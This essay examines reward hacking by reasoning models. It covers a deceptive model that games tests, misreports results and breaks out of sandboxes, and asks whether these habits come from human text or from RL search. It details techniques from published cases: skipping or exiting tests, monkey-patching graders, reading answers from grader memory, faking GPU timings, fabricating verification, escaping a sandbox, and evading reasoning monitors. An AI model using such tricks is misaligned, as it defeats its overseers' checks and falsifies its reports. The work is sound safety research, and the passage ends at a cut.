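# Reward hacking by reasoning models, 2024–2026: conditioning on human text or search beyond it?

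## Reward hacking, reasoning models and the question at issue

Reward hacking means getting a high score from a grader, the program or model that scores the work, in a way its designers did not intend and without doing the task. It is an old problem in reinforcement learning, the family of methods that improve a program by letting it try things and scoring the results. Since late 2024 it has appeared repeatedly in reasoning models, language models that write out a long chain of thought before they answer.

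OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) describes a typical case. OpenAI was training a model of the same class as its o1 and o3-mini on programming tasks. Each task supplied a half-finished code repository and an instruction to make all the unit tests pass (unit tests are small programs that check whether a piece of code behaves as it should). In one attempt, a component called BuildTool was missing. The model left it unwritten and added three lines to a configuration file that pytest, the program running the tests, reads at the start. Those lines define a function that runs before every test and skips it, so no test could fail.

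The function in those three lines is a standard feature of pytest. Programmers use it to skip tests that cannot run on a particular machine, so a model trained on a lot of public code would have learned it. It is less obvious where the model got the idea of skipping every test when asked to make them all pass. Programmers under deadline presumably do similar things, and some of them write about it. The model may have learned the trick from them, and later training may only have made it more frequent. Or people may rarely do this and hardly ever write it down, and the model may have found it through a very large number of graded attempts.

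### How developers make a reasoning model

Developers first pretrain a neural network on a very large body of text, adjusting it until it is good at predicting each token (a word or piece of a word) from the ones before. The result is a base model, which has been trained only to predict text and assigns a probability to every possible continuation of a prompt. The Chinese company DeepSeek pretrained the base model behind its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 on 14.8 trillion tokens, according to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025).

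Supervised fine-tuning usually follows. The model still learns by next-token prediction, but now from prompts with example answers, which for a reasoning model include the working. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that the Allen Institute for AI and its partners used about 2.25 million prompts at this stage for the larger of their two Olmo 3 reasoning models. Their case is unusually useful because they published the data and the intermediate models along with the final ones.

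The next stage is outcome-based reinforcement learning. The model makes complete attempts at a task, called rollouts, which include its reasoning. A grader scores each result, and training relies only on that score. For mathematics, the Olmo 3 grader compares the final answer with a reference answer. For code, it runs test cases. For open-ended chat, which has no such clear-cut check, a second language model scores the response between 0 and 1. DeepSeek's training tasks included 8,000 bug-fixing problems from real software projects, each with unit tests that fail before the fix and must pass after it. These tasks are much like the one that OpenAI's model circumvented.

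A model's prior for a given round of reinforcement learning is the set of probabilities it assigns to outputs just before that round. This can differ a good deal from a human-text prior, which is the prior of a model that has learned only from text people wrote.

DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning of this kind directly to a base model, with no supervised stage, to produce R1-Zero. During training, the average share of problems the model solved in a single attempt on AIME 2024, a competition mathematics exam, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

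### One update, step by step

DeepSeek used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which compares attempts at the same problem with one another. The Olmo 3 team built on GRPO.

For a bug-fixing task, the current model produces 16 rollouts, the number DeepSeek used, with enough randomness in the sampling that they differ. The grader runs the unit tests on each and gives 1 if they all pass and 0 otherwise. Suppose four rollouts pass, three by repairing the bug and one by installing the function that skips the tests. The average reward is 0.25. GRPO subtracts that average from each rollout's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result, called the rollout's advantage, is about +1.7 for each of the four that passed and −0.6 for each of the twelve that failed. The training program then changes the network's weights to make the tokens in the four passing rollouts somewhat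 more probable in their contexts, and those in the other twelve somewhat less.

The rollout that skipped the tests gets the same advantage as the three honest repairs, because only the test results enter the calculation. On a harder task, where no honest attempt succeeds and one rollout in 16 skips the tests, that rollout gets a larger advantage, about 3.9. Ettinger and colleagues left out the division by the standard deviation because it inflates advantages on questions that are much too hard or much too easy. Without it, the hack's advantage is 0.75 in the first case and 0.94 in the second, so the lone hack still has a slightly larger advantage.

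If all 16 rollouts get the same reward, every advantage is zero. As *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) points out, the group then contributes nothing to the update, however many of its rollouts were wrong. So a hack has to turn up in some rollout before training can reward it. Long runs give rare hacks many chances to appear. R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps on 32 questions at a time, with 16 rollouts per question, for a total of about 5.3 million rollouts. A hack with a one-in-a-million chance per rollout would appear about five times in a run of that length, even if training did nothing to encourage it.

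An update that makes one rollout more probable also makes similar ones more probable, including some the model has never produced, because the same weights produce every output. A long series of updates could in principle lead a model to produce outputs that were extremely unlikely under its prior. Much of the dispute is about how often this happens in practice.

The original form of GRPO includes a KL penalty, which discourages the model from moving away from a reference model, normally the model as it stood when reinforcement learning began. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models multiplied by a weight, β. The divergence is the average, over the outputs the trained model now produces, of the logarithm of how many times more likely each output has become. If training turns a behaviour with a prior chance of one in a million into one the model always shows,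 the divergence is at least 13.8, the natural logarithm of a million. DeepSeek set β at 0.001, so the penalty for that change would be roughly 0.014, compared with a reward of 1 for a correct answer. A penalty that small would do little to prevent a hack that works.

DeepSeek also replaced the reference model with the latest version every 400 steps, so for most of the run the penalty measured distance from a recent checkpoint, not from the base model. The Olmo 3 team dropped the penalty altogether, which they described as common practice, and found that training stayed stable without it. These choices matter because the neatest mathematical argument for one of the three views assumes a penalty and a fixed starting point.

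### Hacking in training and hacking in tests

People use "reward hacking" in a narrow sense, for exploiting the reward during training, and in a broad sense, for exploiting any evaluation at any time. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) note both senses and study what models do after training. They count an action as specification gaming if it scores highly on the evaluation function but the developers or users did not intend it.

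OpenAI's agent was hacking in the narrow sense. In that setting, each rewarded rollout makes similar ones more likely. OpenAI saw two hacks spread during training until they affected nearly all the training environments, and the hacking rate fell only after staff patched the bugs that made them possible.

In one test that Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues built, a model has to complete several small tasks, each described in its own text file, and save the answers. One file, which should contain an article to summarise, is empty. A script checks only whether the answer has the right form. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 opened the script, then made up a summary of the missing article. The script's result did not change the model's weights.

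Behaviour like this is only indirect evidence about the effects of earlier training. The model may have practised similar exploits during its own reinforcement learning, or it may have picked up from honest tasks a general habit of reasoning about how answers get checked. It may also be imitating the many people who fill in forms with invented data. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues could not distinguish between the first two explanations because they had no access to the environments in which companies trained the leading models.

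Training runs give a more direct view, because researchers can watch a hack become more frequent as the model is rewarded. But this increase shows only that reward made the hack more common. To learn where the hack came from, researchers have to examine the model from before the training run.

### Why the human-text prior is an idealisation

Looking at the earlier model would settle more if that model had learned only from human-written text, but probably no recent model has. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) sampled 5.1 million web pages from 2019 to 2026 and corrected for their detectors' errors. They estimate that about 24% of crawlable pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026, compared with almost none before 2022. Web crawls are a main source of pretraining text.

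The problem is smaller for older models. The growth rates that Visokay and colleagues give imply a share of around 11% at the start of 2025, and the base models behind the first reported cases would have been trained on even earlier text. The share in training data also differs from the share of pages because developers filter what they collect, but filtering is imperfect. DeepSeek trained its base model only on ordinary web pages and e-books and did not deliberately add synthetic text, yet it found that some of the pages contained a significant number of answers written by OpenAI's models.

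Some of the newer text is about reward hacking itself. OpenAI's account of the skipped tests includes the code and the reasoning that led the model to it. Pretraining data gathered after March 2025 could include both. If a model trained on such data skips its tests in the same way, we can't safely conclude that it learned the trick from human programmers.

Supervised fine-tuning further blurs the distinction between human text and search, and does so more directly. The reasoning in Olmo 3's fine-tuning examples came largely from QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, two models that had already been through reinforcement learning. Before that stage, the team had also mixed reasoning written by OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o4-mini into a late phase of pretraining. DeepSeek-R1 was itself first fine-tuned on R1-Zero outputs that human annotators, and then another language model, had rewritten in a more conversational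 style. A model can therefore learn by imitation what another model found through reinforcement learning. A habit of thinking about graders could presumably spread the same way.

A study may show that reinforcement learning only amplified what was in the model's prior when the run began. Concluding that the behaviour came from people also requires knowing what the prior was learned from. R1-Zero is a cleaner case than most here because it had no supervised stage between pretraining and reinforcement learning.

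### The question and the three views

Does reinforcement learning on graded tasks mostly select behaviour already in human text, or does it find strategies that imitating people would almost never produce?

The answer affects how well anyone can predict what these models will do. If training only selects from human text, the hacks to expect are limited to the tricks in that text, though there would be many of them. Developers could study how people cheat on tests and audits, sample the base model many times to see which tricks appear, and perhaps filter out the worst of the material. If training searches beyond human text, finding no sign of a hack in the corpus or the samples is much less reassuring, because a hack that emerges thousands of steps into training may be in neither.

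On the conditioning view, fine-tuning reweights what the prior already contains, as Bayesian updating reweights hypotheses given new evidence. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) made this case, and *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) took up the argument but treated the formal result as only suggestive about real training runs.

On the search view, reinforcement learning finds strategies that the prior would almost never produce. DeepSeek's researchers reasoned similarly when they gave R1-Zero no example answers, because they suspected that human patterns of reasoning would limit what the model explored. But *DeepSeek-R1* also credits pretraining with supplying the plausible candidate solutions from which reinforcement learning selects the good ones, which is close to the conditioning view.

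According to the selection view, training spreads traits the model already shows. How fast a trait spreads depends on how common it is, how much reward goes with it and how well it transfers between tasks. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) offers a formal framework for measuring these selection pressures. The view explains less about where a trait first came from, and it allows for a rare trait to become dominant.

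Repeatedly sampling the base model behind OpenAI's agent on the same repository would help test the competing explanations for the skipped tests. If the conditioning view is right, the base model should write the skipping function at some modest rate, and more often when the prompt suggests a careless programmer. If the search view is right about this hack, the function might not appear even in a very large number of samples. Someone who holds the selection view would expect a rate above zero in the model that entered reinforcement learning, and would mostly want to know how fast training raised it and on which other tasks.

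## What reasoning models have been reported to do

The skipped tests are one case among many. Developers and outside testers have published examples from several companies' models, nearly all from programming tasks, where the grader is a program that the model can often access. The examples fall roughly into four kinds. The model may special-case the tests, writing code that gives the right output for them and for little else. It may alter the tests or the scoring code. It may retrieve an answer that someone left accessible. Or it may tamper with the measurement, so that slow code looks fast or a wrong result looks right. Some of the more elaborate hacks combine several of these.

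Ordinary programmers do some of these things every week and others almost never, so the kinds bear differently on where the behaviour comes from.

### Special-casing the tests

In February 2025 Anthropic described special-casing in its system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet (the report on testing published with the model). When working as a coding agent, Claude sometimes returned the exact values the tests expected instead of solving the general problem. It usually tried several general solutions first, running the tests and debugging the failures. After repeated failures, it wrote special cases for the tests that still would not pass. Contradictory tests and awkward edge cases made this more likely. Claude often labelled the special cases with a comment such as "# special case for test XYZ".

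Anthropic attributed the behaviour to reward hacking during reinforcement learning. User testing had missed it because it was rare in normal use, but automated classifiers found it in the training transcripts. Anthropic made partial fixes and advised customers to ask explicitly for general solutions. The system card gives no before-and-after comparison to support the attribution, though Anthropic's staff could read the transcripts. In its next system card, Anthropic distinguished hard-coding (writing a solution that directly outputs the expected values) from special-casing (writing one that isn't general enough). Taucher (2025) quoted this distinction on a forum for users of the proof language Lean.

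Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, describe in full the training run that OpenAI announced in March 2025. Several of its hacks were of this kind. One agent had to update a genetic algorithm, a program that develops better solutions by giving each candidate a fitness score. It noticed that the tests only expected a fitness of zero, so it set every score to zero. Another noticed that the tests checked a single function, judged the real task hard, and made a verification step always return true. A third repeatedly failed to write a correct solution, then wrote "Let's hack" in its reasoning and returned the error codes that the tests expected.

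All of this is familiar human behaviour. Textbooks on test-driven development recommend returning a constant as a first step towards a real function, and students return constants to get past automatic graders. Volkswagen's engine software recognised emissions tests and cut emissions while they ran. The comment in Claude's case is odd, because someone trying to fool a grader would be unlikely to label the trick, while a programmer leaving a placeholder for a colleague would. Claude may have been imitating that honest habit in a setting where no colleague will finish the job and the placeholder earns full marks.

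By 2026, similar behavior had appeared in a task with no test suite, where the only grader was a human reader. In its system card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI describes how GPT-5.6 Sol, working for an employee, edited a research draft to state that it had computed and verified an equation when it had done neither. When the employee challenged it, the model found that the script assigned the known target value to the result. OpenAI reports other instances of cheating and fabricated research results in internal use, at low absolute rates. It suspects that the problem is partly caused by the model's greater persistence, and found it more pronounced when the system prompt stressed persistence.

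### Altering the tests or the scoring code

The two hacks that took over OpenAI's training run both kept tests from doing their work, although neither involved editing a test.

The first was an early exit. In Python, the call sys.exit(0) ends a program and reports status 0, which by convention means no error. A bug in the environment let an agent make this call before all the unit tests had run and still collect the reward. In Baker and colleagues' example, the agent noted in its reasoning that the file reader it had to write would be hard to implement and that the exit would end the tests gracefully. It added, "This is unnatural but tests might pass", and the tests did pass.

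The second hack used SkipTest, an exception (an error signal) in Python's standard testing library. A test normally raises it when it can't run, for example because a package is missing. The agent raised it from functions outside the testing framework. When a test called one of those functions, the exception reached the test runner, which recorded the test as skipped instead of failed.

Either trick worked on almost any task in the collection, so both spread widely before staff patched the bugs. Staff spotted the early exit at about the same time as their automatic monitor, a copy of GPT-4o told to look for hacking, but the monitor caught SkipTest before staff did.

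A flaw shared by the environments would explain part of this spread, because an agent that had earned a reward with the trick in one repository could use it unchanged in the next. The first appearance is harder to explain. Neither of OpenAI's two accounts gives a rate for these hacks in the model before the run, so they could have been fairly common from the start or extremely rare. Programmers use both exit calls and SkipTest all the time. An exit call that ends a test run early is a familiar accident that programmers write about. Raising SkipTest from a product's own code is stranger, because it has hardly any legitimate use there.

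Baker and colleagues also trained a less advanced model in the same coding environments. This time they deliberately left the test files editable but told the agent in the prompt not to touch them. They counted a solution as cheating if it passed every test as submitted but failed at least one after they undid the agent's changes to the tests. The share of cheating solutions rose steadily during training, and editing the tests was the easiest exploit for the agent to learn. The true rate of cheating was probably higher, since the count left out hard-coded answers. OpenAI published the BuildTool example as a rollout from this agent, not from the frontier run.

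Claude 3.7 Sonnet also rewrote troublesome tests to match its own output. A year later, complaints about Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview still included deleting failing tests, according to *Reward Hacking*, a summary of that model's system card. Programmers also delete failing tests and joke about it, so a model could learn the tactic from public code without discovering it through search.

OpenAI had blocked changes to the tests in its frontier run, so some agents altered the code that the tests relied on. One kept getting errors from pandas, a widely used library for handling tables of data. It wrote a small imitation of pandas inside the repository, then deleted or stripped down 19 other files until every test passed. Python could load the imitation because a local file can take precedence over an installed library of the same name.

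In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (June 2025), METR, a research nonprofit that tests AI models, reported a more direct attack on a grader by OpenAI's o3. The task was to write software that solves programming-contest problems. Instead, o3 monkey-patched the grader, which means it replaced one of the grader's functions, while the program was running, with one that always reported success. The first version failed because the grader required an asynchronous function (one it can wait for while other work goes on) and o3 had written an ordinary one. o3 diagnosed the mismatch, rewrote the function and submitted a trivial program for every problem, which gave it an accuracy of 100%.

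Monkey-patching is routine in Python testing. A programmer who wants to test a web shop without charging anyone's card will replace the payment function with a dummy. o3 did this in reverse, writing a program that replaced part of the test. Fixing the asynchronous function was also ordinary debugging. A model that had learned both skills from human code would only have needed to use them on the grader, and the unusual part is why it did.

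### Retrieving the answer

Many graders check answers against a correct one, which developers don't always hide well. In OpenAI's frontier run, an agent searching for relevant files found a compiled copy of the reference solution that should not have been there. It decompiled the file into readable code and copied the result. Another agent wrote a program that opened the test file while the tests were running, found the value needed to pass and returned it. Baker and colleagues say they are not sure why it chose such a complicated method.

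OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the typical hack as a shortcut, such as finding the answer on a public website or in a project's version history, but adds that hacks have become more complex as models have improved. In one example, an agent that had to recreate a software package found an unknown vulnerability in the testing interface, used it to access the original package, and copied that into its submission, which received a high reward. The agent briefly questioned in its reasoning whether this was allowed. In July 2026, several OpenAI models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, escaped the isolated environment where OpenAI was testing their cybersecurity skills and got into outside systems. OpenAI considers their search for ready-made solutions a primary cause.

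METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol that June and saw it put exploits into its intermediate submissions on one task, so that the grading process would reveal parts of a hidden test suite. On another task, the model extracted hidden source code that stated the expected answer.

Human text contains both the idea of taking such shortcuts and the methods for doing so. Students look up answers, players in hacking competitions take pride in getting around the intended puzzle, and decompiling programs is an established craft with its own manuals. But a hired programmer who stumbled on the reference solution would probably ask before copying it, and the models rarely asked. They may have learned from competition write-ups that they can use anything they can reach, or they may equally have learned in training that asking earns no reward.

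METR observed that, on the programming-contest task, o3 often wrote code to read the answers as if it had access to them, though there were none. METR still counted these runs as reward hacking because the behaviour looked like something that hacking during training might have instilled. That is plausible, since a habit rewarded in training could persist where it gains nothing. But public collections of contest problems often come with solutions, so a model that had read about such collections might also look for solutions without trying to cheat.

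The models mentioned what they were doing in most of these cases, which may partly reflect how people found the cases. Baker and colleagues used a simple text search to recheck the two widespread hacks. A monitor that read the agent's reasoning along with its actions had caught 95% of the instances, compared with 60% for a monitor that saw only the actions and final outputs. They found all the less widespread hacks on their list with the kind of monitor that reads reasoning, which is best at finding hacks that the agent talks about.

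A test by Anthropic suggests that models do not always disclose hacks in their reasoning. Its researchers gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet multiple-choice questions with a fragment of grader code that gave away an answer. When the model switched to that answer, its reasoning almost never credited the code. These were quiz questions rather than coding tasks, but the published record probably still overrepresents hacks that models disclose in their reasoning.

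### Tampering with the measurement

In one of METR's speed tasks, o3 had to write a fast kernel, a small program that runs on a graphics processor (GPU). The grader computed the correct result with its own code, then timed o3's kernel and compared its output with that result. o3 wrote a function that searched back through the call stack, the chain of functions waiting for one another to finish, until it found the correct result in the grader's memory. The function then returned that result without doing the computation itself.

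o3 also interfered with the timing. A GPU runs its work in the background, so a program timing that work must wait for the GPU to finish, a step called synchronisation. o3 disabled synchronisation when its code loaded, so the grader's call to wait did nothing and the timer could stop before the GPU had finished.

In another speed task, o3 returned a fake tensor (an array of numbers) with the right shape and data type but only one stored element. It had redefined equality for this kind of tensor so that comparing it with anything reported a perfect match. The measured running time was about zero.

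A programmer could have learned each of these parts from documentation. Debuggers and logging tools read the call stack. Beginners timing GPU code often forget to synchronise, and tutorials include warnings that this produces impossibly short times. Python's own testing library contains an object that counts as equal to everything, which programmers use when a particular value doesn't matter. Beginning students learn to redefine equality for a new type of object.

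Searching the grader's memory for the answer while also stopping its clock is a much less familiar combination, and it takes some planning. Someone may have published it before, perhaps on a forum about competitive benchmarks, but this is difficult to check because the combination has no name to search for. In a code comment, o3 calls the grader "the Kaggle scorer". Kaggle hosts data-science competitions, where entrants have long looked for leaks in the scoring, so o3 could have picked up the approach from there. But this is only one comment, and o3 may have taken the word from the task's files.

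Baker and colleagues report an anecdotal impression that their agents found more complex and harder-to-detect hacks as OpenAI scaled up reinforcement learning. This could be because more training let the search find hacks it had not reached before, or because the model became a better programmer and could carry out ideas it already had.

### How often o3 hacked

METR also measured how often o3 hacked on HCAST, which consists mostly of software tasks, and on RE-Bench, which consists of harder research-engineering problems. o3 hacked in 0.7% of its HCAST runs. Hacking was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench, at 30% of runs or more, and o3 hacked in every run of one RE-Bench task. These figures come from an earlier version of o3 than the one OpenAI released, but METR saw similar results with the released version.

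METR suggests several reasons for the gap. On RE-Bench the model could see the entire scoring function, which made it easier to get around and may have prompted the model to attack it. RE-Bench tasks may also be harder, and they used different software to connect the model to the task. The visible scoring function matters most for the question of origins, because a prompt that contains scoring code resembles documents in which people discuss how to beat a scoring system. Even a model that only continued text would therefore become more likely to attack the score. METR did not run the same tasks with the scoring function hidden, so it could not say how much of the gap came from the model seeing it.

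The detection methods also differed. On RE-Bench, METR's staff investigated unusually high scores, found hacks in three groups of tasks, and then read every run in those groups. They found far more cases by doing so, because many attempted hacks had failed and so hadn't produced high scores. HCAST scores have a ceiling, so METR had Claude 3.7 Sonnet read the transcripts and flag suspicious ones for a person to check, a method METR calls crude. Some of the 43-fold difference may therefore reflect the closer reading of the RE-Bench runs.

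METR compared the two methods on a set of RE-Bench runs by an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Both found two of the hacks, the monitor alone found another two, and the search for high scores alone found one. With only five cases, the comparison mainly shows that each method misses some hacks, and METR warns that its totals may be serious underestimates. METR also left one task out of its count because it could not tell whether models that used forbidden functions of the PyTorch library were cheating or had forgotten the rule.

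METR assumes that its tasks resemble OpenAI's training tasks, and so takes these rates as evidence that o3 learned to cheat for reward in training.

### Whether o3 knew what users wanted

Older examples of reward hacking often seemed to be misunderstandings, as when a boat-racing program circled forever collecting points, with no concept of a race. o3 could at least sometimes identify its hack as contrary to what the user wanted. After it had planned the attack on the kernel grader, METR asked whether the plan adhered to the user's intention, and o3 answered "no" ten times out of ten. On some other tasks, it consistently answered that its hack was what the user wanted.

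METR then tested whether instructions could stop o3 from reward hacking on a task about making a training script run faster. It added one of several instructions to the prompt, ran the model 20 times with each, and counted how often o3's first response contained a plan to hack. Telling o3 not to cheat, or to solve the task in the intended way, made almost no difference. When the prompt presented the work as help for scientists whose research had real consequences, o3 still planned a hack in 14 of 20 runs. This framing was somewhat contrived, as METR concedes, and o3 may have recognized that.

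These results rule out simple ignorance, at least on the tasks where o3 disowned its plan, but they are less help in deciding between imitation and search. People also cheat knowingly, and a model trained on their writing would have seen many examples of characters who cheat and admit it when asked. The failure of plain instructions is harder to explain by imitation alone, because in ordinary text a request not to cheat usually precedes honest work. It would make sense if training had rewarded cheating so heavily that a sentence in the prompt could no longer outweigh it.

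METR also pays people to attempt its tasks, with more money for higher scores, so they too could have gained by cheating. METR knew of only one case in which a person had hacked in the way the models did. People had easier ways to cheat, such as starting their clock late, which METR saw on rare occasions. METR suspects that people without those options might have behaved more like the models.

The comparison makes it unlikely that o3 was behaving like a typical programmer given the same task, but the hacks may not have been rare in o3's prior. METR's workers had a paying client who might check their work. The internet also contains writing by hackers, competition entrants and bored students, so public text may describe exploits far more often than paid professionals commit them.

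### The record in 2026

Later models show no clear trend. METR measures a model's ability by its 50% time horizon. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains this as the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. METR normally counts a run with cheating as a failure, which gave GPT-5.6 Sol a horizon of about 11.3 hours. Counting those runs as successes gave more than 270 hours, and leaving them out gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considers none of these numbers a robust measurement.

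METR reported that the detected cheating rate was the highest of any public model it had tested with its standard agent software, but it did not publish the percentage. METR notes that prompts and task wording can affect such rates. When it discarded the cheating runs, it had no data left for several of the most informative long tasks, so cheating must have been common on those tasks. OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the post, though METR says it changed no conclusions as a result.

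In the reported cases, models tend to hack most when honest attempts are failing. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote special cases after several failed attempts, and OpenAI's agent wrote "Let's hack" only after it got stuck. Frustrated people behave the same way, which is consistent with models imitating human text. But reinforcement learning could also produce this pattern, because GRPO assigns a large advantage to a lone successful hack in a group of failed attempts.

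When tested on impossible tasks, models hack at high rates that vary widely from model to model. *Reward Hacking* reports that Claude Mythos Preview hacked 37.5% of the time on impossible coding problems, or 20% with a prompt that told it not to. These rates were lower than those of any earlier Claude model on the same test.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a sharper drop. OpenAI took the hardest problems from a benchmark of cybersecurity exercises, in which the model must find a secret string, and planted a second copy of the string in the test infrastructure, outside the assigned target. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the planted copy in 55.4% of attempts. GPT-6 Astra never did, and solved 1.3% of the problems honestly. OpenAI ran the test without its usual safeguards and chose problems that would make cheating as tempting as possible,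 so the 55.4% figure does not show how often the model cheats in everyday use. The company had penalised cheating on other tasks during Astra's training but had not trained it on this kind of trap.

Astra also did better on ordinary work. OpenAI replayed 54,218 tasks from its own employees with both Astra and Sol and used a monitor to flag misbehaviour. Minor flags, which include reward hacking, occurred in 13.62% of tasks for Astra and 19.46% for Sol. The possibility of a test came up in Astra's reasoning in 9.6% of these replays, compared with 2.8% for Sol, which makes the improvement somewhat harder to interpret. However, serious flags were still about 57% less common for Astra when OpenAI excluded replays in which either model suspected a test.

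The UK's AI Security Institute separately tested Astra on difficult cybersecurity challenges in a simulated environment. Astra went after outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the rules did not specify whether the internet was off limits, and in 2 of 500 when they excluded it more explicitly. The added instruction greatly reduced this behavior, whereas METR's had made almost no difference with o3.

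## The view that training conditions a model of human text

Claude 3.7 Sonnet labelled its placeholder code, as programmers do, and o3 admitted to cheating when asked, as people who cheat often do. On the conditioning view, we should expect such resemblances because the behaviour comes from the people whose writing the model learned to predict, and reinforcement learning only shifts probability towards the outputs that score well.

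Conditioning a probability distribution on a fact means discarding every possibility in which the fact is false, then scaling up the probabilities of the rest until they sum to one. Suppose 2% of novels end with a duel, but a third of those set in Russia do. Conditioning on a Russian setting raises the probability of such an ending to a third without changing any of the novels.

*Conditioning Predictive Models* treats a pretrained language model as a predictor of what a "camera" would show, where the camera is the process by which people write text and developers collect and filter it. A prompt conditions the prediction on that particular text appearing. Training on a reward can supply a less direct condition, such as "some text that meets these requirements". The paper calls this idea the RLHF conditioning hypothesis, after reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which the reward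 represents people's preferences. It describes the hypothesis as "plausible, but uncertain".

A predictor of this kind may write something that nobody in its training data could have written, if it predicts that such a writer would exist under the given condition, though it is still limited to what some conceivable human could do. So under the conditioning view, nobody needs to have published o3's combined attack on the GPU timer and the grader's memory, as long as the model had learned both techniques and gave the combination some probability when the scoring code was in its input.

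The view also explains how hacking can occur even when training works perfectly. *Conditioning Predictive Models* borrows an example in which a camera watches a diamond in a vault. We can condition on the camera showing the diamond, but not on the diamond being there. Some of the worlds that meet this condition are ones where a thief has taken the diamond and put a screen showing it in front of the lens. Unit tests have the same limitation, because conditioning on a pass keeps outputs that fix the bug along with those that only make the tests report success.

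### From reward and penalty to Bayes' rule

Korbak, Perez and Buckley made the formal case in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*. Fix a prompt, and let y be a complete output, π₀(y) its probability under the prior, π(y) its probability under the trained model and r(y) its reward. Training with a KL penalty of weight β tries to maximise

J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log[π(y)/π₀(y)]

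where both sums run over all possible outputs. The first sum is the average reward and the second is the KL divergence from the prior.

The best π takes only a few lines to find, and *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) sets them out. The probabilities must add up to one, so we add a Lagrange multiplier λ for that constraint, differentiate with respect to π(y) and set the result to zero:

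r(y) − β(log[π(y)/π₀(y)] + 1) + λ = 0

The 1 and the λ are the same for every output, so they can go into a constant:

log π(y) = log π₀(y) + r(y)/β + constant

Taking exponentials gives the optimum, usually written π*:

π*(y) = π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Z, the sum of π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) over all outputs, makes the probabilities add up to one. If one output scores one point more than another, the optimum multiplies its probability relative to the other's by exp(1/β).

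Bayes' rule has the same form. The probability of a hypothesis given some evidence is its prior probability times the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by the overall probability of the evidence. Here π₀(y) is the prior, exp(r(y)/β) stands in for the likelihood and Z is the divisor. A likelihood can't exceed 1, but subtracting the same amount from every reward leaves π* unchanged, so we can shift the rewards until the highest is zero, which makes exp(r(y)/β) at most 1.

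The "evidence" is a stipulation, rather than an observation, that the output is good by the standard of the reward, and β determines how much weight it carries. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues explain in *Interactions with other approaches*, a part of *Conditioning Predictive Models* also published as a post, that the update is modest with a strong penalty and infinite with none. Since exp(r/β) is exp(r) raised to the power 1/β, DeepSeek's weight of 0.001 amounts to counting the same evidence a thousand times. A commenter on the post similarly compared the weak penalties that developers use in practice to Bayesian updating on a data set that contains every example fifty times.

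*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) shows that the amount by which any model falls short of the best achievable J exactly equals β times its KL divergence from π*. Raising J during training is therefore the same as moving the model closer to the posterior, π*. Statisticians call this variational inference, which means approximating a posterior by searching for the nearest distribution that a given kind of model can represent. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) restates the result for an agent's entire trajectory, so the result can apply to long coding tasks as well as single answers.

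Korbak and colleagues go further and suggest that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for fine-tuning language models. Maximising reward alone tends to collapse the model onto a few repetitive outputs, whereas some methods that match a target distribution work well without reinforcement learning. They conclude that fine-tuning works because of the matching. This argument is more persuasive for stories or conversation than for bug fixes, where giving the same correct repair every time is not a problem. They also acknowledge that their account does not explain why average reward rises roughly in line with the square root of the KL divergence during training on human feedback.

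### Pass/fail rewards, with an example

Now let the reward be 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, as with unit tests. After the shift, the likelihood is 1 for every passing output and exp(−1/β) for every failing one. As β tends to zero, the second number vanishes. If p is the prior probability of passing, what remains is

π*(y) = π₀(y)/p for outputs that pass, and 0 for the rest.

This is exactly the prior conditioned on passing. We could sample from it without any training by running the original model repeatedly and discarding the failures. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2025) notes that this distribution is the closest to the original model in KL divergence among all those that always pass. If the original model passes with probability p, each passing output becomes 1/p times as likely, so the divergence is log(1/p).

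On an easy task, the prior might produce an honest solution with probability 0.02 and a successful hack with probability 0.0001. These are totals over all outputs of each kind, since any single long output has a tiny probability. The chance of passing is then 0.0201, and hacks make up 0.0001/0.0201, or about 0.5%, of the passes. After conditioning on passing, the model always passes and hacks about once in 200 attempts. Its KL divergence from the prior is log(1/0.0201), or about 3.9 nats.

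Suppose that on a hard task the hack is just as likely, but the probability of an honest solution is only 0.000001. The chance of passing is then 0.000101, and about 99% of passes are hacks. The KL divergence is 9.2. The model's initial probability of hacking and the reward are the same on both tasks. Hacks dominate the passes on the hard task only because conditioning has so little honest success to amplify.

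With a larger β, the update stops short of this limit. These are the percentages of all outputs that pass, and that are hacks, at the optimum for several values of β:

| β | Easy task: passes | Easy task: hacks | Hard task: passes | Hard task: hacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.3% | 0.03% | 0.03% | 0.03% |
| 0.2 | 75% | 0.4% | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| 0.1 | 99.8% | 0.5% | 69% | 68% |
| 0.001 | 100% | 0.5% | 100% | 99% |

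Doubling β from 0.1 to 0.2 nearly eliminates hacking on the hard task, where the model mostly goes back to failing, and reduces passes on the easy task by about a quarter. The penalty suppresses whatever was improbable at the start of training, whether it is a hack or honest work.

### The ratio test

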